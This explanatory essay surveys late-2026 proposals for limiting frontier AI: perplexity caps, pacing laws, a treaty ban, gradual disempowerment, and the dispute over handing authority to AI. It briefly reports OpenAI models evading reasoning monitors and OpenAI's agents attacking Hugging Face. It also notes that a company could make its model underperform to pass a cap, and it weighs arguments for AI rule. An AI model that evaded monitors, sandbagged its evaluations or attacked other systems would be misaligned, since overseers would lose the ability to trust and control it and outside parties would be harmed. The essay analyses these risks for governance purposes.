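To enforce a cap on capability, someone has to measure it. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it did not see in training. At each step, the test records the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The published score, log-perplexity, is an average over all n tokens:

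> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain of the right token would score 0, while one that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The second model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published its scores on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The two middle columns below show the scores converted, assuming natural logarithms.

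| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Next stage | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, while perplexity remains informative. But he says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68–0.70. Developers can therefore treat a falling score as a warning to expect new abilities, but they still have to find out what those abilities are and whether they are dangerous.

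The score can also stay the same while a model becomes much more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning, and Pachocki accepts that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. A cap set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have stopped few of the models OpenAI released before 2026. A company that reached a cap today could likewise keep making its model more capable without breaching the cap.

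Companies' scores are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's negative logarithms for a whole file add up to 300. The model scores 1.0 if it splits the file into 300 tokens, but 0.8 if it splits it into 375, and that gap is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text with the same method of splitting, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies measure prediction per byte of text instead.

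Nobody knows the best possible score either, because some text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the best possible score is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. If regulators set thresholds at equal intervals, the last one might therefore allow a far larger jump in ability than the first.

OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but its statement also doesn't identify a score on the scale that corresponds to human ability. The published scores measure prediction of OpenAI's internal code, and people's ability to guess the next token of a program is a poor measure of what they can understand or control.

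These weaknesses matter less if a threshold only triggers closer testing. For that purpose, perplexity may be a better measure than the more familiar one, computing power. A METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, notes that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

### Who would check, and the cost of stopping alone

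The published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. He suggested that developers might first need a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not say who would verify that they had one.

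Compliance with the cap would be harder to verify than most AI test results. Companies usually want a high result, so an examiner has to guard against exaggeration. Under a cap, a company would want its model to look less capable, and it could easily submit an earlier version or make the model predict badly. An examiner would need enough access to find out independently which models the company had trained and which it was using.

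The 2026 statement leaves open how to enforce the limits and what governments should do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested limiting how fast AI capability could grow each year and creating an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits.

Without enforcement, cautious companies fall behind less cautious competitors. OpenAI says its pause in September had "a real competitive cost" and that it paused without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

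A company that stops alone may also achieve little for everyone else. If it is three months ahead and never resumes, the next company reaches the same threshold about three months later, or somewhat later if that company relied on copying the leader. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, even if every US company stopped, they might delay a dangerous system by less than a year.

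### Amodei's proposal to slow the pace

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had already called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons, set out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents behaving this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

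His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

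The first step would provide the kind of examiner that OpenAI's cap needs, and Altman has promised to match it. The other two depend on governments. President Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei gave the newspaper some grounds for this claim, since he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China can't pull ahead during a slowdown.

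The day OpenAI published its statement, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations and block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. The laws would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

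A waiting period has more effect as development gets faster. Suppose only the newest model can build its successor. If building it takes 90 days, a 14-day wait reduces output from about 4.1 new models a year to 3.5. If AI could do the work almost instantly, the same wait would allow 26 models a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. The longer wait would leave people time to test each model even if they contributed nothing to building it. In practice, developers could keep working with older models while they waited, so the slowdown would be smaller.

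Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution.

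Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front in the hope that competitors will follow its example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify doing so. Amodei replies that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and people would lose its benefits.

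### A treaty ban

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, thinks governments should prohibit superintelligence altogether. In an essay for Persuasion, he argues that no known technical method would let people control AI vastly more capable than themselves. He proposes that the United States ban the development of superintelligence at home and negotiate an international treaty. Countries in the treaty would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

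According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice also want a halt until there is broad scientific agreement and strong public support.

| | OpenAI's cap | Amodei's pacing | Miotti's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How far AI exceeds people | How fast AI improves | Whether anyone builds superintelligence |
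| What inspectors would examine | Perplexity and monitorability | Companies' work, from inside | Chips and data centres |
| Why companies would comply | Left open | Voluntary agreements, then laws | National laws and international pressure |

Compliance with Miotti's plan is the easiest for outsiders to check. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to produce them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

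Miotti accepts that this advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 chips today and the number halved every year, it would need about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller buildings, some of them hard to tell apart from ordinary data centres.

Miotti compares the treaty with controls on nuclear weapons and notes that nobody has used one in conflict since 1945. But several more countries have built them since, and have avoided nuclear war by choosing not to use them. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it because, by Miotti's account, its owners might not be able to control what it did.

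The treaty would also need to define superintelligence before anyone had seen it. Negotiators would probably have to choose a measurable substitute and would face the same difficulties OpenAI has with perplexity.

### The view that the alarm is misplaced

A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. An AI that could design a virus could also design a vaccine, so a ban might remove the means of preventing a disaster. The reply also disputes that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, that machines can improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop their own goals.

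The point about measurement is a good objection to a cap on general intelligence, but it is less reassuring about danger. An AI system that can break into most computers is dangerous even if it is bad at music. The reply may well be right that improvement will level off, but that might not happen before AI becomes more capable than its supervisors.

The reply also says that AI is more transparent than earlier software because users can read a chatbot's deliberations directly. But OpenAI's newer models have sometimes evaded monitors that read their reasoning.

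The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more developed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society enormously. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and organisations must change how they work before they can use those products safely and profitably. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control during this process, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may develop AI, because restrictions concentrate power in a few organisations.

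Their account fits AI companies less well than industries where mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. If dangerous abilities appear first inside such companies, slow adoption elsewhere may provide little protection.

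Their prediction also depends on organisations continuing to pay people to supervise AI. If supervision becomes slow, and expensive compared with the mistakes it prevents, competition will push organisations to stop paying for it.

### How people could give authority away

Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims and has an employee check each decision. Each check costs $18. One check in 100 leads to a correction, which saves $500, so a check saves $5 on average. The insurer would save $13 a claim by dropping the checks, or $13 million a year on a million claims. Its competitors would then have to do the same or charge their customers more.

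Each company's decision makes sense on its own figures. But the checks also kept thousands of people able to settle claims without AI. No company counted that as a benefit, because most of the value went to everyone else. Ten years later, the experienced staff have retired and nobody has trained replacements. If the government orders people to take over again, insurers may not be able to comply without leaving customers unpaid for months.

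The insurers still had the right to overrule the AI but had lost the practical power to do so. No alarm would have warned them, because someone with proper authority approved every step. A permission gate would not have helped either, since it enforces whatever limits its owners choose.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, describes this process for a whole economy in "The Silent Consensus", a lecture he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagines companies whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can, even with AI's help. Owners who insist on taking part only slow their companies down. Over time, markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, although no AI has rebelled and nobody wanted this.

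Some people object that humanity doesn't control the world now, because nobody is in charge of it. Ball agrees that nobody has central control, but replies that humans collectively still decide what happens and that no other species competes with them for that role. Humans could lose that role even though they have never had a single government.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to politics and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces these contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence laws, and a government that gets most of its revenue from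 AI companies may be reluctant to resist them.

Reasons other than incentives for looking after people may matter more than this argument implies. Societies support children, who pay no taxes and cannot strike. But children depend on adults who have power and care about them, so the comparison is reassuring only if whoever holds power after the change also cares about people.

A cap on superintelligence would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because the insurer's AI only needs to be good at settling claims. A legal duty to keep some decisions with people would address the problem more directly. The duty would bind every insurer, so none would lose customers by complying. But it would make insurance more expensive, and foreign competitors might not have to follow it.

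### The dispute over Anthropic's views

In November 2026 leading AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over authority to AI. Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

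Three days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed people will and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson disputed this account and told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

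Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI with autocracy, whose supporters have always called it faster and wiser than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up self-government for efficiency.

He also distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. AI could take over many such tasks, though he would limit its role in building more powerful AI. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also accused competitors of talking about human agency while selling the same kind of automation as Anthropic.

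Amodei's earlier remarks complicate his denial, and The Straits Times notes that he did not address them. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to decisions on which lives or safety depend. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give people orders. The February remark is compatible with his later position, since people can let a machine take priority in an emergency, as with TCAS, and still keep the power to change the rule. In 2024 he was predicting an outcome rather than recommending it.

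Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements as far as he knows. The closest he found to an exception was a slide in a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts reflected Amodei's own view. He also suspects many of the criticisms of Anthropic come from OpenAI, its main competitor. Axios and Amodei could both be right, since some Anthropic employees may hold a view that he rejects.

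The distinction between doing tasks and governing is less clear than Amodei suggests. An AI that decides whom a tax office investigates and which patients a hospital treats first is doing tasks, but the people affected might reasonably say that it governs them. Ball warns that enough delegated tasks add up to a transfer of power.

The idea of handover also appears outside Anthropic. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large, unnamed AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her conversations there show that some people in the industry hold this view, but not how many.

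### The case for handover

Teslo identifies the blogger Scott Alexander as a prominent defender of handing control to AI. He considers several versions of the idea and, as she reads him, seems to favour building a godlike AI and letting it choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people first satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. The argument is that if the AI shares people's values and has much better judgement, their power to overrule it will mostly let them make things worse.

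Supporters of handing control to AI can add that human control means control by particular people. Whoever commands a superintelligence could become a dictator nobody can remove, whereas an AI that cared about everyone might not allow that. Supporters can also point to competition. An OpenAI employee known as roon says that organisations tend to hand more of themselves over to AI whatever their original goals. If people will lose authority anyway, they may do better to transfer it deliberately to a system they have tested than to lose it gradually to whichever systems are cheapest.

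The main difficulty is meeting Alexander's condition that people satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned. They would have to judge a system far more capable than they are, probably with help from other AI systems whose honesty they would also need to establish. A mistake would be permanent, because nobody could take authority back after handing it over.

Whether to wait depends on how dangerous continued human control would be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is not really aligned, and ten more years of research would reduce that to 1%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk of another permanent catastrophe in those ten years is below about 4%. Many supporters of handover would put that risk much higher, because they expect competition, misuse or a less careful developer to cause a disaster first.

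Some objections remain even if the AI is certain to be benevolent. Teslo asks when most of humanity would have consented to such a system and what democracy would mean under it. Ball argues that a citizen doesn't lose the right to take part in public decisions just because a neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason a cleverer machine should change that. A benevolent AI might return many decisions to people if they wanted to make them, but they would govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it.

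Mowshowitz doesn't want handover either, but says nobody has a workable alternative except not building superintelligence. He calls the industry's position "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that company leaders know handover is unpopular, so they talk about democracy and human control without explaining how people would keep either. Jan Leike of Anthropic has also rejected handover. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated.

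The charge is largely fair to OpenAI's statement, which describes a limit but not how to enforce it. It is less fair to Amodei, who has proposed specific laws, though these would slow the approach to superintelligence without establishing how people would control it once it existed. Barak's proposal to use AI monitors addresses that later stage, but it depends on keeping trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz's own preference is not to build superintelligence, but someone would have to enforce that against every company and country, a problem Miotti's treaty has yet to solve. Even if it were enforced, insurers and tax offices could keep delegating decisions to the AI they already have.
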